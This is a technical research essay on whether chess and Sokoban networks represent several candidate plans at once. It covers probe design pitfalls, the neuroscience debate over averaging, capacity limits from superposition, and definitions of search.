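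Researchers should also count candidate moves separately for each network and position. In the position de Groot used most, 19 players together considered 22 first moves, but each considered only 4.8 on average. Pooling results from several networks could similarly exaggerate how many moves each one represents.

Leela computes its policy in a single forward pass, so the quick first choices in the study by Raab and colleagues are a better human comparison than choices made after 15 minutes of thought. Researchers could test whether the Sokoban network considers more candidates when given extra thinking steps.

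Leela's lines and those of human players can look more similar in length than they are. Cruz found a noticeable effect from the fifth move in Leela's lines but only a small one from the seventh, while de Groot's grandmasters averaged 6.8. But Cruz used puzzles with long winning lines, and de Groot's figure is the average of each player's longest line in one position. A better comparison would give Leela and human players the same positions and record the length of every line.

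Detecting a return to an earlier line requires measurements at several stages of the computation. In one of Leela's forgotten puzzles, a queen sacrifice lost its early lead and later regained it. This resembles a return, but the evidence covers only first moves. To show that Leela returned to the line, researchers would have to find that the later moves stopped affecting the sacrifice's score and then began to affect it again.

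Researchers could test for neglected moves with pairs of nearly identical boards, like those in the checkmate experiments. However, a network trained only to win isn't rewarded for a quicker checkmate, so the familiar line should be clearly worse. For example, it could win a knight while an unfamiliar line wins the queen. On the second board, a small change would make the familiar line fail.

If the later moves of the better, unfamiliar line affected its first move's score only on the second board, the familiar solution had probably kept the network from developing that line, much as it did with the chess players. If they affected the score on both boards, the network had represented the better line even when the familiar solution was available.

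## How measurements can hide unchosen plans or invent them

The number of plans a study finds can depend on how it measures them. Most probes for future moves are trained on what the agent went on to do, so they tend to miss any plan it did not carry out. Averages over many positions can instead show two plans when each position contains only one. Neuroscientists have argued about averages in similar studies of monkeys choosing between two targets.

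The most direct way to detect plans that probes miss is to train probes on different labels. However, a probe can often predict the new labels from the board, so this change can also increase false detections of plans the agent doesn't represent.

### Probes that learn only what the agent did

To train a probe, researchers need a correct answer for every example. Bush and colleagues took these answers from the agent's later behaviour, as did Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024. If the network also represented a route that the agent never took, the answers did not include it, and training would have treated any sign of it in the probe's output as an error.

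Suppose a box can go right or down, and one activation gives the strength of each direction. The values for right and down are (1.0, 0.8) when the agent goes on to push right, and (0.8, 1.0) when it goes on to push down. Both directions are strongly present either way, but the probe only has to predict which push will happen. The sum of the values is always 1.8, so it doesn't help. The difference is 0.2 in one case and −0.2 in the other, which predicts the push perfectly. The probe might therefore learn this rule:

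log odds of right over down = 20 × (right − down)

| Activations (right, down) | What the network represents | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.8) | Both directions, strongly | Right, 98% |
| (0.8, 1.0) | Both directions, strongly | Down, 98% |
| (0.2, 0.0) | Only right, weakly | Right, 98% |

The first and third rows give the same output, so the probe's confidence doesn't show whether the other direction is present. A less confident probe has the same problem. With a multiplier of 5 instead of 20, the output would be 73% for right in both rows.

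The labels also affect how researchers interpret a probe's score. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's predicted pushes that happen) and recall (the share of actual pushes that it predicts). When they made the agent wait five steps, the score rose over the 15 extra ticks. They interpret this rise as the plan improving.

The score could also rise because a rival route disappears. In the opening Sokoban example, each route has four pushes, and both start from the same square. Suppose the probe finds all four pushes of the route the agent takes and the other three pushes of the rival route. Four of its seven predictions are correct, so precision is 57%, recall is 100% and F1 is 0.73. If the rival route then disappears, F1 rises to 1, although the chosen route has not changed. Bush and colleagues present evidence that the agent searches deeper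 with the extra ticks, so disappearing rivals are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

In chess, Sandmann and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring their probe on each puzzle's solution, not on Leela's move.

### Three design choices that hide more

Both Sokoban probes assign each square one class, either a direction or "never", so they cannot show two directions on the same square. The label also covers only the next box to leave the square. If a second box will cross it later in another direction, the probe cannot show that push, even though the agent will carry it out.

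The "never" label can train a probe to hide the rest of an unchosen route. Suppose the "down" activation at the top-right corner is 1.0 when the box will pass through that corner, 0.8 when the network represents that route but the agent takes another, and 0 when no route goes there. The correct labels are "down", "never" and "never". A probe can match all three by answering "down" only when the activation is above 0.9, which hides the unchosen route. A threshold of 0.4 would reveal the route, but training would penalise the probe for answering "down" in the second case.

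Most squares are labeled "never" because boxes cross only a few of them. Bush and colleagues therefore averaged the F1 scores of the five classes, so that a probe could not score well by predicting "never" everywhere. Averaging gives each of the rare directions the same weight as "never", but it doesn't change the labels.

The third choice is which steps of each episode to include. The 2024 data left out the first five, when the plan is still forming and rival routes are most likely to be active together. A probe trained only on later steps would have few examples of two strong rivals, and might decode them incorrectly if researchers later applied it to the first steps.

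Bush and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the last of the three ticks in each step, then used them to follow plans from tick to tick. If the network represents directions somewhat differently at the earlier ticks, the probes could also miss a competing plan that appears only briefly at those ticks.

### Two planned reaches, or one at a time

The dispute about monkeys concerns the dorsal premotor cortex, a brain area that helps to prepare arm movements. Cisek and Kalaska (2005) studied its activity while a monkey had two possible targets and did not yet know which was correct, in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex*. They found that 43% of the direction-sensitive cells involved in the task fired if either target was near their preferred direction. Together, the cells produced two sustained signals, one for each reach. They concluded that the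 motor system first represents both options and then selects one.

*Motor planning under uncertainty* describes a weakness in early evidence that monkeys plan reaches to two targets at once. Early studies used single electrodes, which record only a few cells at a time, so researchers had to combine many trials. The combined activity would point to both targets even if the monkey planned only one reach per trial, to one target on some trials and to the other on the rest.

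Cisek and Kalaska checked whether a monkey was planning both reaches or picking one target at random on each trial. They counted how often a neuron was more active with one of the targets in its preferred direction than it typically was with the targets at right angles to that direction. This should happen on about half the trials if the monkey picks one target at random, and on a much higher share if it plans both reaches.

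Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found a flaw in the check for simultaneous plans. They simulated monkeys that planned only one reach at a time. The check correctly showed no sign of two plans when the monkeys chose at random, but wrongly indicated two when they nearly always started with the same target.

Suppose a monkey always plans to reach right when the targets are left and right. A neuron that prefers right is active on all of these trials, whichever target is correct, just as it would be if the monkey had planned both reaches. A neuron that prefers left stays quiet, which should offset the first neuron's activity. But the analysis chooses each neuron's preferred axis from its activity on two-target trials, so it will tend to assign the left-preferring neuron to another axis, where it is more active.

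To avoid averaging, Dekleva and colleagues recorded between 108 and 154 neurons at once in two monkeys. They used trials with one target to learn the pattern of activity for planning a reach in each direction. They then measured how close the activity on each two-target trial came to the patterns for the two reaches. They combined the two measurements into an index, where 0 indicates a single plan and 1 indicates two. The table shows how much of the activity scored above 0.2.

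| Activity | Monkey C | Monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded with one target | 3% | 1% |
| Simulated with two plans | 84% | 87% |
| Recorded with two targets | 6% | 3% |

If the simulations are realistic, these figures imply that only about 4% of monkey C's two-target activity and 2% of monkey M's reflected two plans. The monkeys also strongly preferred some targets, starting with the favoured one of a pair about 75% of the time on average. The older check fails under these conditions.

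Dekleva and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have encouraged simple planning. Both targets reappeared before the monkey had to move, so it didn't need to remember them. The ability to hold two plans at once might also develop only after extensive training.

Suriya-Arunroj and Gail (2019), in *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process*, replied with a task that required more memory. Monkeys had to work out two possible reaches from a pair of arrowheads and remember both until the final instruction. The sizes of the arrowheads showed how likely each reach was to be correct. Among trials with the same odds, neural activity during the wait barely predicted which reach the monkey would choose. If the monkey had already settled on one reach, the activity should have predicted the choice well.

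Suriya-Arunroj and Gail also compared neurons with opposite preferences recorded at the same time. Suppose one neuron prefers left and another prefers right. If the monkey plans only one reach per trial, the neurons might fire at 10 and 2 spikes per second on half the trials, and at 2 and 10 on the other half. If it plans both reaches on every trial, both neurons might fire at 6. Each neuron's average is the same in both cases, but in the first case one neuron fires less whenever the other fires more. They found that this opposition weakened as the two reaches became equally likely, which suggests that the monkeys were planning both.

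They argue that the number of plans depends on the task and the monkey's strategy, and report seeing single plans in their earlier work. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* lists further monkey studies that favour parallel plans. The researchers agree that an average over trials cannot by itself show whether a monkey holds one plan or several.

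The averages from Leela's positions with two good first moves have the same weakness. But researchers studying artificial networks have less reason to rely on averages than neuroscientists do. Neurons are noisy, so neuroscientists need many trials or many neurons, whereas Leela produces the same activations every time it processes the same position.

### Several moves in one image

An average can also appear in a single output. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard, with blue on the piece's starting square and red on its destination. The model starts from random noise and normally removes it in 20 steps. If it stops after one step, the picture often shows faint marks for several moves.

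The training method offers a simpler explanation for these marks than several plans, because it penalises the squared difference between the model's prediction and the correct picture. When the model cannot yet determine which move to mark, it minimises this penalty by producing an average of the possible pictures. The strength of the marks correlated closely with how often the same squares were chosen in full 20-step runs (0.95 for starting squares and 0.93 for destinations). The one-step picture is therefore much like a policy, showing how likely each first move is but not what would follow.

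Averaging can even favour a worse plan. On one map, the model had to find the lowest-cost path, and the best route went around a band of high-cost terrain for a total cost of 9. Many of the good routes started by moving towards the band, so the one-step mark in that direction had a strength of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for the move around it. Following the strongest mark each time led across the band, for a total cost of 10. With 20 steps, the model marked the correct move at full strength.

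### Continuations that the probe works out itself

A probe with enough capacity can compute a continuation even if the network has not. Bush and colleagues compared probes that read one square with probes that read a three-by-three patch. On the raw board, the larger probes did significantly better, presumably because they could use nearby walls, boxes and targets to compute the next push. On the agent's activations, they did only slightly better, which suggests that the network had already included this information in each square's activations. If a probe improves a lot when it is made larger, it may be computing the plan itself.

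Simple rules can also find many correct moves in chess. Razlighi and colleagues tested one on 10,000 Lichess puzzles: give checkmate if possible, otherwise make the best capture, otherwise give check. It found the correct first move in 38.0% of the puzzles, compared with 5.5% for a random legal move. Rival lines may be even easier to guess, because a tempting wrong move is often an obvious capture. A probe that predicts such a move may have learned only that captures are common.

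The untrained-network baselines in the Leela studies measure how much a probe can extract from the board after random processing. But a trained network also represents facts about the current position, such as which squares a bishop attacks, and a probe could combine these into a continuation that the network never computed. A stricter baseline would give the probe a list of such facts and the first move, but not the network's activations. Only accuracy beyond this baseline would count as evidence of look-ahead.

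As another check, Razlighi and colleagues removed or moved one piece in each chess puzzle, then used the engine Stockfish to see whether the original move was still best. Their image model kept its move on 82.3% of boards where that move was still best, but on only 35.3% of those where another move was now clearly better. Copying the move from the most similar training position gave 36.2% and 32.1%, so this method hardly responded to the change. Researchers could test a probe similarly by moving a distant piece so that a rival line fails and checking whether the probe stops predicting that line.

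### Labels for the plan not taken

A researcher could get labels for an unchosen line by using a chess engine to find how play would continue after the second-best first move. The researcher could also force the network to play that move and record how it continues. Cruz used Leela's own continuations in this way to decide which squares to patch. None of the Leela or Sokoban studies described so far trained a probe on either kind of label.

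The two labeling methods can give different answers. An engine may choose a continuation that the network would never play. Forcing a move shows how the network itself would continue, but the network may compute that continuation only after it receives the new board. Using both methods would show whether the probe's success depends on the source of the labels.

Standard chess puzzles are also a poor source of alternative lines. Razlighi and colleagues checked the alternatives with Stockfish and found another move about as good as the solution in only 0.2% of starting positions. Positions from ordinary games should offer a choice between good moves much more often.

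The probe also needs a separate yes-or-no output for each direction, so it can detect both. However, separate outputs don't help if the labels come from the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example, the output for "right" would be trained to be yes for (1.0, 0.8) and no for (0.8, 1.0), so it would again learn the difference between the two activations.

If the labels include both routes, the correct answer is yes for both directions in each case. The researcher would add levels with only one route, where the activations might be (1.0, 0.0) or (0.0, 1.0). Each of the probe's outputs could then learn to answer yes when its own activation is above about 0.4, and the probe would detect both routes.

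The disadvantage is that possible routes are easier to read from the board than the agent's eventual choice, so the probe might learn which routes the walls allow even if the network doesn't represent them. Researchers would need to train the same probe on the raw board with the same new labels, and count only how much better the network's probe performs than the board's.

### Comparing good and bad lines in chess

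Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used better and worse lines from the same position to study an older type of Leela network. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a large set, on pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contained the activations for the position where both lines began. One also included the activations for a later position on the best line, and the other included those for a later position on a worse line.

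The method divides the features into a common group, c, and a distinguishing group, d. Along with the usual training objectives, it minimises

|c⁺ − c⁻| + |d⁺ × d⁻|

where + marks the best line and − the worse one. The first term makes the common features similar in both examples. The second discourages any distinguishing feature from being active in both.

As a check, Poupart trained a probe to predict from the features which kind of line an example came from. Its F1 score was 0.566 with the distinguishing features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. Guessing at random between two equally frequent classes would give about 0.5, so the separation is weak. Poupart writes that the common features worked better, which contradicts the paper's table.

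The method also isn't suited to finding two plans in one position. Each example includes a board from later in the line, so a feature may describe what has already happened on that board rather than a plan the network represented at the start. If the starting position's activations contained both plans, those activations would be the same in both examples, and training would assign the plans to the common features. A better test would train the autoencoder on starting positions alone, then check whether separate features predict each line and are active at the same time.

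### Reading and changing the network directly

When single activations have a clear meaning, researchers can read them directly and avoid the problem with labels. In the worked example, they would see 1.0 and 0.8. Taufeeque and colleagues could do this in 2025 because they had identified the Sokoban network's path channels. They argue that the earlier probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. For box movements, editing the channels worked in 86.3% of cases, only slightly more often than editing with the probe.

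Even so, the agent's behaviour can influence which channels researchers recognise. Taufeeque and colleagues supported their labels by measuring how well each channel predicted movements that actually happened. A channel that mostly represented rejected routes would score poorly. Such channels could be among the 21 for which they found no clear meaning, though nobody has tested this.

Interventions can show whether a decoded plan matters, but they need several comparisons. When Bush and colleagues used random probes to try to send the agent along a longer path, the success rate averaged 27.8% across five probes, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. At least one of the random probes must therefore have worked in more than half the levels. Researchers who used only that probe for comparison might have concluded that their trained probe was no better than chance, while researchers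 who used only an ineffective one would have overestimated the difference.

Researchers should also test each input separately, as Sandmann and colleagues did for one line, but disturb both lines in the same position.

Before concluding that an agent represents only one plan, researchers should check that their method can find two when both are known to be present. Dekleva and colleagues used simulated activity for this, but the Sokoban network allows a more direct test. Cutting the connections between its "down" and "right" channels leaves two routes active in a level with equal options. If the 2024 probe still shows only one route there, its failure to find a second route in ordinary levels is not evidence that the network represents only one.

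## How many plans a network could hold at once

A network's capacity limits how many plans any probe can find in it. A rough calculation suggests that one of Leela's vectors could hold about 12 separate moves before they became hard to tell apart. It could hold fewer whole lines, because it would also have to record which moves belong together, and computing with the moves takes more room than storing them.

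Researchers have proved bounds for simplified networks and tested how many tasks and words language models can hold at once. None of these studies measured the limit for plans in a game-playing network.

### Interference between stored moves

Suppose a network gives each possible move its own random vector of length 1 with d entries, and stores k moves by adding their vectors:

s = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k

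To check whether the sum contains a move, the network takes the dot product of that move's vector with s. For a move in the sum, the result is about 1, because the vector's dot product with itself is 1. For any other move, the result should be 0, but the k vectors in the sum add some interference.

The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√d in size, and is as likely to be positive as negative. The k products therefore partly cancel, and their total is typically about √(k/d). The network has to avoid false readings for all N possible moves, and the largest of N such readings is about √(2 ln N) times the typical one:

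largest false reading ≈ √(2k ln N / d)

A natural threshold is one half, midway between 0 and 1. The largest false reading stays below it if

k < d / (8 ln N)

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) proves a version of this limit for large k and N, with N − k in place of N.

In Leela, each square's vector has 768 entries, so d = 768. N is 1,858, the number of moves Leela can output. Of these, 1,792 are moves that a queen or a knight could make on an empty board, which also cover the moves of every other piece. The other 66 are for promotion. A pawn can reach the last rank in 22 ways and become any of four pieces, so each way needs three moves beyond the one already counted. Since ln 1,858 is about 7.53, the limit is 768 / (8 × 7.53), or about 12.8, so the vector can hold up to 12 moves.

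The readings get gradually less reliable as more moves are added to the sum. With 12 moves in the sum, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of the other 1,846 reads above one half. With 20 moves, about two that aren't in the sum would read above one half on average, and with 40, about 26 would.

### How the assumptions change the number

The figure of 12 depends on how the network stores and reads the moves.

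| Change to the assumptions | Moves held |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| The threshold is about 0.61 instead of one half | 19 |
| The network uses sparse decoding | 51 |
| Other contents of the vector add noise of about 0.1 to each reading | 5 |
| Each move's vector extends over all 64 squares | 816 |

Raising the threshold helps because far more moves are outside the sum than in it, so detecting a move that isn't there is a greater risk than missing one that is. Li and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold, which for Leela's figures allows 19 moves at once.

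Sparse decoding considers all the moves together and looks for a small set whose vectors add up to s. One method, the Lasso, needs about 2k ln(N − k) dimensions, which allows 51 moves. It takes more computation than a single dot product, but *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that transformers can carry out a similar method over several layers.

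Leela's vectors also have to represent the pieces, their attacks and much else, which reduces the number of plans they can hold at once. Vompa notes that interference and other noise use up the same margin for error, so the more there is of one, the less the network can tolerate of the other.

The calculation also assumes that all the moves in the sum are equally strong, although a rejected move may be much weaker than the preferred one. If the preferred move has a strength of 1 and its rival 0.2, interference from the preferred move alone would give about five other moves readings above 0.1, half the rival's strength. A strong preferred move can therefore make a weak rival hard to detect even when the sum contains few moves.

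The calculation also assumes that the k moves are selected at random. For a typical move outside the sum, some set of five other moves would produce interference totaling more than one half. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that to read every possible set of k items correctly with dot products, a network needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly as k². Vompa shows that growth in proportion to k is enough if the set is chosen independently of the vectors' directions.

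Real candidate moves are not a random selection, so Leela could hold more or fewer than 12 at once. Training might separate the vectors of moves that often compete, or give similar moves similar vectors. If there were no more than 768 possible moves, the network could place all their vectors at right angles to one another, so they would not interfere.

### Matching moves to lines

A line is harder to store than its moves, because the network also has to record which moves go together. Suppose White has two lines, each starting with a sacrifice:

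- **Line A:** knight to g6, pawn takes g6, rook to h4.
- **Line B:** bishop takes h7, king takes h7, queen to h5.

If the network adds the vectors of all six moves, the sum doesn't show whether the rook move follows the knight sacrifice or the bishop sacrifice. Swapping the two third moves leaves the sum unchanged, but it would ruin line A, because the black pawn on g6 could take the queen on h5. Even if each vector also encodes when its move is played, the same sum fits four pairs of lines. With three lines, it would fit 36 sets.

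A network that holds several plans at once has to keep track of which steps belong to which plan. Cognitive scientists call this kind of difficulty the binding problem. The graph puzzles raise a version of it, because a sum of all the nodes reached so far does not record the routes to them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel exploration in language models probably requires superposing whole reasoning strategies, not single tokens.

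One solution is to multiply vectors instead of only adding them. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) describes a computing system that stores a variable and its value as the product of their vectors, multiplied entry by entry. A network could store the two lines in the same way:

s = a₁ * a₂ * a₃ + b₁ * b₂ * b₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the moves of line A, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are those of line B. If every entry is 1 or −1, multiplying a vector by itself gives 1 in every place. To find what follows the knight sacrifice and the pawn capture, the network multiplies s by a₁ and a₂:

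a₁ * a₂ * s = a₃ + a₁ * a₂ * b₁ * b₂ * b₃

The result contains the rook move, a₃, plus a random-looking product that acts like ordinary interference. Swapping the third moves would now change s, so the network could distinguish the two cases.

Each product takes up as much room as a single move, but the network has to distinguish it from many more alternatives. There are about 6.4 billion three-move sequences, including illegal ones. Replacing N with N³ triples the logarithm, so the limit falls from 12 moves to four lines. Four lines also contain 12 moves, so storing the moves separately would take about the same room but wouldn't show which ones belong together. If the network has already identified the first two moves of a line, it only has to distinguish among 1,858 possible third moves, and the limit returns to about 12 lines.

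### When two lines use the same square

Leela and the Sokoban network can avoid much of this interference because they keep separate activations for each square. In the example, Leela can represent the player's four moves on g6, h4, h7 and h5, so no square has to hold more than one.

Leela still has to link h4 with g6. The attention head L12H12 seems to provide such links in many puzzles, although on Cruz's artificial boards with two checkmates it also linked squares from different lines. The original problem would return if the rook and the queen both went to h5 instead, because that square's single vector would have to represent which piece arrives after which sacrifice.

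In Sokoban, the links are part of the route, because the direction on each square leads to the next square. This works as long as the routes don't meet. Without the wall in the opening example, the box could take either of these two routes through the middle square:

- right, down, down, right
- down, right, right, down

Both "down" and "right" would be active on the middle square, since one route leaves it going down and the other leaves it going right. But two other routes produce exactly the same values on every square:

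- right, down, right, down
- down, right, down, right

The activations therefore don't show which pair of routes the network has found. This often doesn't matter, because all four routes reach the target. But if the agent cannot walk around the box to turn it in the middle, only the first two work.

The short-term and long-term channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found solve part of this problem, because they keep two pushes over the same square apart if the pushes happen at different times. But two rival routes for one box would use the same square at about the same time, so they would compete in the same short-term channels.

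### Storing moves and computing with them

To choose between lines, a network also has to evaluate each one, and it can't always do this from the sum of their representations. Suppose line A is worth 3 points and line B is worth −1. If a layer estimates value linearly, its estimate for the sum is 2, which doesn't show which line is better. The network has to process the lines separately in some way, for example at different squares or in different attention heads.

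A network can store fewer moves at once if a single layer must detect combinations of them than if it only has to read each one. Li and colleagues consider a layer that checks every pair of items to see whether a vector contains both. The layer adds the readings of the two items, so the total should be about 2 if both are present and 1 if only one is. The margin on either side of the midpoint is still one half, but the total now includes the interference from both readings. With Leela's figures, their formulas reduce the limit from 12 moves to five, or from 19 to seven with the best threshold. They derived these formulas for very large networks, so the figures for Leela are rough. A network could avoid the lower limit by first deciding which single moves are present and then combining the answers, but this takes another layer.

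Researchers call this kind of processing computation in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detects every possible pair among m features. With one neuron per pair, 1,858 moves would require about 1.7 million neurons. In one of their constructions, each neuron instead takes input from a random group of features and responds when at least two are active. A later layer checks a particular pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons that take input from both features. If only a few features are active at a time, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

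These factors matter at Leela's size. One step in the proofs uses a number of neurons proportional to the eighth power of log m, which is about 10 million for 1,858 moves. That is more than the number needed to give each pair of moves its own neuron. The result describes how the number of neurons needed grows in very large networks, but it doesn't predict how many Leela would need.

Errors also build up when one such computation feeds into another. Hänni and colleagues therefore add layers that reduce the interference after each step. With these layers, a deep network with d neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

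*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems including detecting pairs, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n output features. This limit exists because the parameters have to specify which features to combine, and a layer of n neurons has only about n² connections to store this information. But the number of features that n neurons can represent without computing them can grow exponentially with n.

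This is a limit on everything a network can compute across all inputs, not on how many candidates it can process for one input. Adler and Shavit's construction, designed for inputs with a few active features, gives some idea of how network size grows with the number processed at once. Allowing up to v active features multiplies the size needed by about v × 2^v × log m. The part v × 2^v is 8 for two active features, 384 for six and 49,152 for 12. Better constructions may exist, so this doesn't show that every network must be that large.

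Trained networks may not use these methods. Adler and Shavit report that a later study found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the usual way, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that a network can appear to compute in superposition without doing so.

The theory gives another reason for caution with probes. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the combination of any two features easy to decode. A probe could therefore detect the combination "knight to g6 and rook to h4" in Leela's activations even if Leela had never linked the two moves.

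### Several tasks in one forward pass

Experiments show that language models can produce answers to several tasks at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts that mixed examples of three or four tasks, with 20 examples of each. In one prompt, the examples showed sums with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish. When the prompt ended with "91 + 83", the model divided its probability among the different forms of the correct answer.

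GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B each typically gave noticeable probability to the correct answers of at least two tasks in all four mixtures of tasks tested. The split was often uneven, though all tasks had the same number of examples. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, in capitals or lower case, the models gave almost no probability to the last letter.

A network doesn't seem to need training on mixed tasks to handle several at once. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve one of eight characters from a string, with only one task in each training prompt. When they later gave it prompts with equal numbers of examples from two tasks, it assigned each task's answer a probability of about 50%.

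However, some of the tasks require mostly the same computation. For example, the model has to add 91 and 83 only once to answer in any of the four forms. The results are also only next-token probabilities, which are weak evidence of plans.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer with K attention heads per layer can perform K tasks at once. It uses different heads for different tasks, so the tasks hardly have to share space. A chess network could similarly use different heads for different lines. The number of heads would then limit how many lines it could hold at once more than interference between the lines would.

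*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether a second task interferes with counting by measuring how far models could count before making mistakes, with and without the other task. Two control tasks of similar size left the average limit at 90% to 103% of its usual value. In each of the two models tested, one of the real tasks lowered it further. The second task seems to compete with counting for some limited resource, but the result doesn't show how many tasks a model could carry at once.

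### Words that a model has ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 article by researchers at Anthropic, comes closer to counting what a model holds at one moment. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They then broke each activation down into a few of these directions.

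In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 directions were typically active at once, and together they explained at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Several directions can belong to a single idea, so the model may have been representing fewer than 25 separate ideas.

To count how many unrelated items the model could hold at once, the researchers had it read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words were among the 25 strongest. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category rather than recalling many separate words.

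The model was only reading the lists, which didn't require it to keep every word active. It could still have retrieved an earlier word through attention, so six is not a limit on its memory. When the researchers told the model to think about two concepts at once, it could do so even at a single token. But it had difficulty working through a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding an unrelated concept, which again suggests that computing takes more capacity than storing.

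A network may also keep fewer alternatives than it has room for. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of two countries' vectors. The early layers represented the two countries roughly in proportion to the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations were close to those for one country or the other. There should be enough room for both at that depth, so something other than a lack of room seems to cause the shift to one country. The Sokoban network also drops one of two equal routes, even though it has separate places to store both.

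The word directions could also help count plans for a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", these directions showed "fight" as the planned ending before the model had started the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the model changed both the ending and the word before it, which went from "coming" to "morning". Researchers could collect many such openings, count the possible endings active at each line break, and test whether each ending leads the model to write different words before it.

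### Measuring the limit for plans

The Sokoban network is probably the easiest place to measure how many alternative plans a game-playing network can hold at once. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for one box into its memory, and the network extended both. A researcher could write in three or more routes and count how many the network extends to the target before it drops any.

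Repeating the test without the connections that let directions suppress each other would help to show what sets the limit. If many more routes survived, competition was the main constraint. If the routes still failed or merged, the network probably lacked the capacity to represent them separately. The researcher would need to compare routes that cross with routes that don't, because only crossing routes require the network to record which way each one continues.

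The same measurement would be harder in Leela. At most three first moves can meet Cruz's probability threshold of 0.3, so researchers would have to lower it to 0.2 or less to look for five lines. They would then disturb each line's third move separately, as in the test for two lines, and count the lines in which this lowered the first move's logit.

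## What one represented line implies for a claim of search

A network may still be searching even if researchers examine every layer, using methods that could detect two lines, and only ever find one. The main definitions of search don't require rival lines to be present at the same time. A single line is also compatible with several simpler processes, and experiments could distinguish most of these possibilities.

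### Competing definitions

The 2024 definition of search from Taufeeque and colleagues requires a network to have several plans, evaluate them and select among them. The definition allows the plans to be partial, and the network may evaluate them by rules of thumb instead of predicting exact positions.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Bush and colleagues define a weaker notion, planning, in which an agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

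| Definition | What the network must consider | Can it qualify with one line at a time? |
|---|---|---|
| Search (Taufeeque and colleagues) | Several plans, complete or partial | Yes, if it works through several in turn |
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | A space of outputs, plans or strategies | Yes, if it works through several in turn |
| Planning (Bush and colleagues) | Plans, with no minimum number | Yes, perhaps even with a single plan that it checks |

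A simple program can search one line at a time. It follows a line to the end, records the line's first move and value, then clears the line and follows the next. It replaces the record whenever a new line has a higher value. It can compare a hundred moves this way while holding only one line, one recorded move and that move's value. Human chess players also seem to search one line at a time.

Some commentators make the opposite argument. They say that a network would gain nothing from looking ahead unless it compared lines, so look-ahead is already evidence of search. However, looking ahead along one line can pay off by itself. Suppose a type of sacrifice wins in 60% of the positions where it looks promising and loses in the rest, while a quiet move always gives an even chance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, always sacrificing scores 0.6 on average and always playing the quiet move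 scores 0.5. A network that follows the sacrifice to its end, and plays it only when it works, scores

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The network gains 0.2 without representing anything that would follow the quiet move.

### Five explanations for a single line

In the earlier chess example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it and a rook gives checkmate on h4. Suppose this is the only line researchers find in a network.

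The network may have examined other lines earlier. To confirm this, researchers would have to find the later moves of another line at an earlier layer or tick, and show that the network kept a record of how good that line was. They could test for such a record by varying how much the lines win. Suppose the first line wins a knight, worth 3 points. A network that compares lines should choose the second line if that line wins a rook, worth 5, and the first if the second wins only a pawn. A network that accepts the first satisfactory line should choose the knight both times. If only one line is present from the first layer to the last, the network did not examine several lines in turn.

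The Sokoban network's plans change over time, but the 2024 study found no separate value for each plan. Leela has only 15 layers, which leaves little room to examine lines one after another. In the single-line puzzles, information about the third move seems to reach the first move's square only around layer 12.

The network may also have discarded the other lines before researchers looked, as the Sokoban network soon did with one of two equal routes. Researchers can check by reading the earliest stages and by blocking the suppression of other lines. If a second line then persists, the network had started to develop it, but if none appears even at the earliest stages, there was probably none to discard.

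A network can discard alternatives without comparing them. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at the research group FAR AI, describes a network that solves mazes with only one route between any two points. It fills in the dead ends, then the corridors that lead only to filled ones, until one path remains. The network never has to represent a wrong route as a plan or work out which route is better. To show that early discarding is part of a search, researchers would need to find that the predicted outcome of each line determines which one survives.

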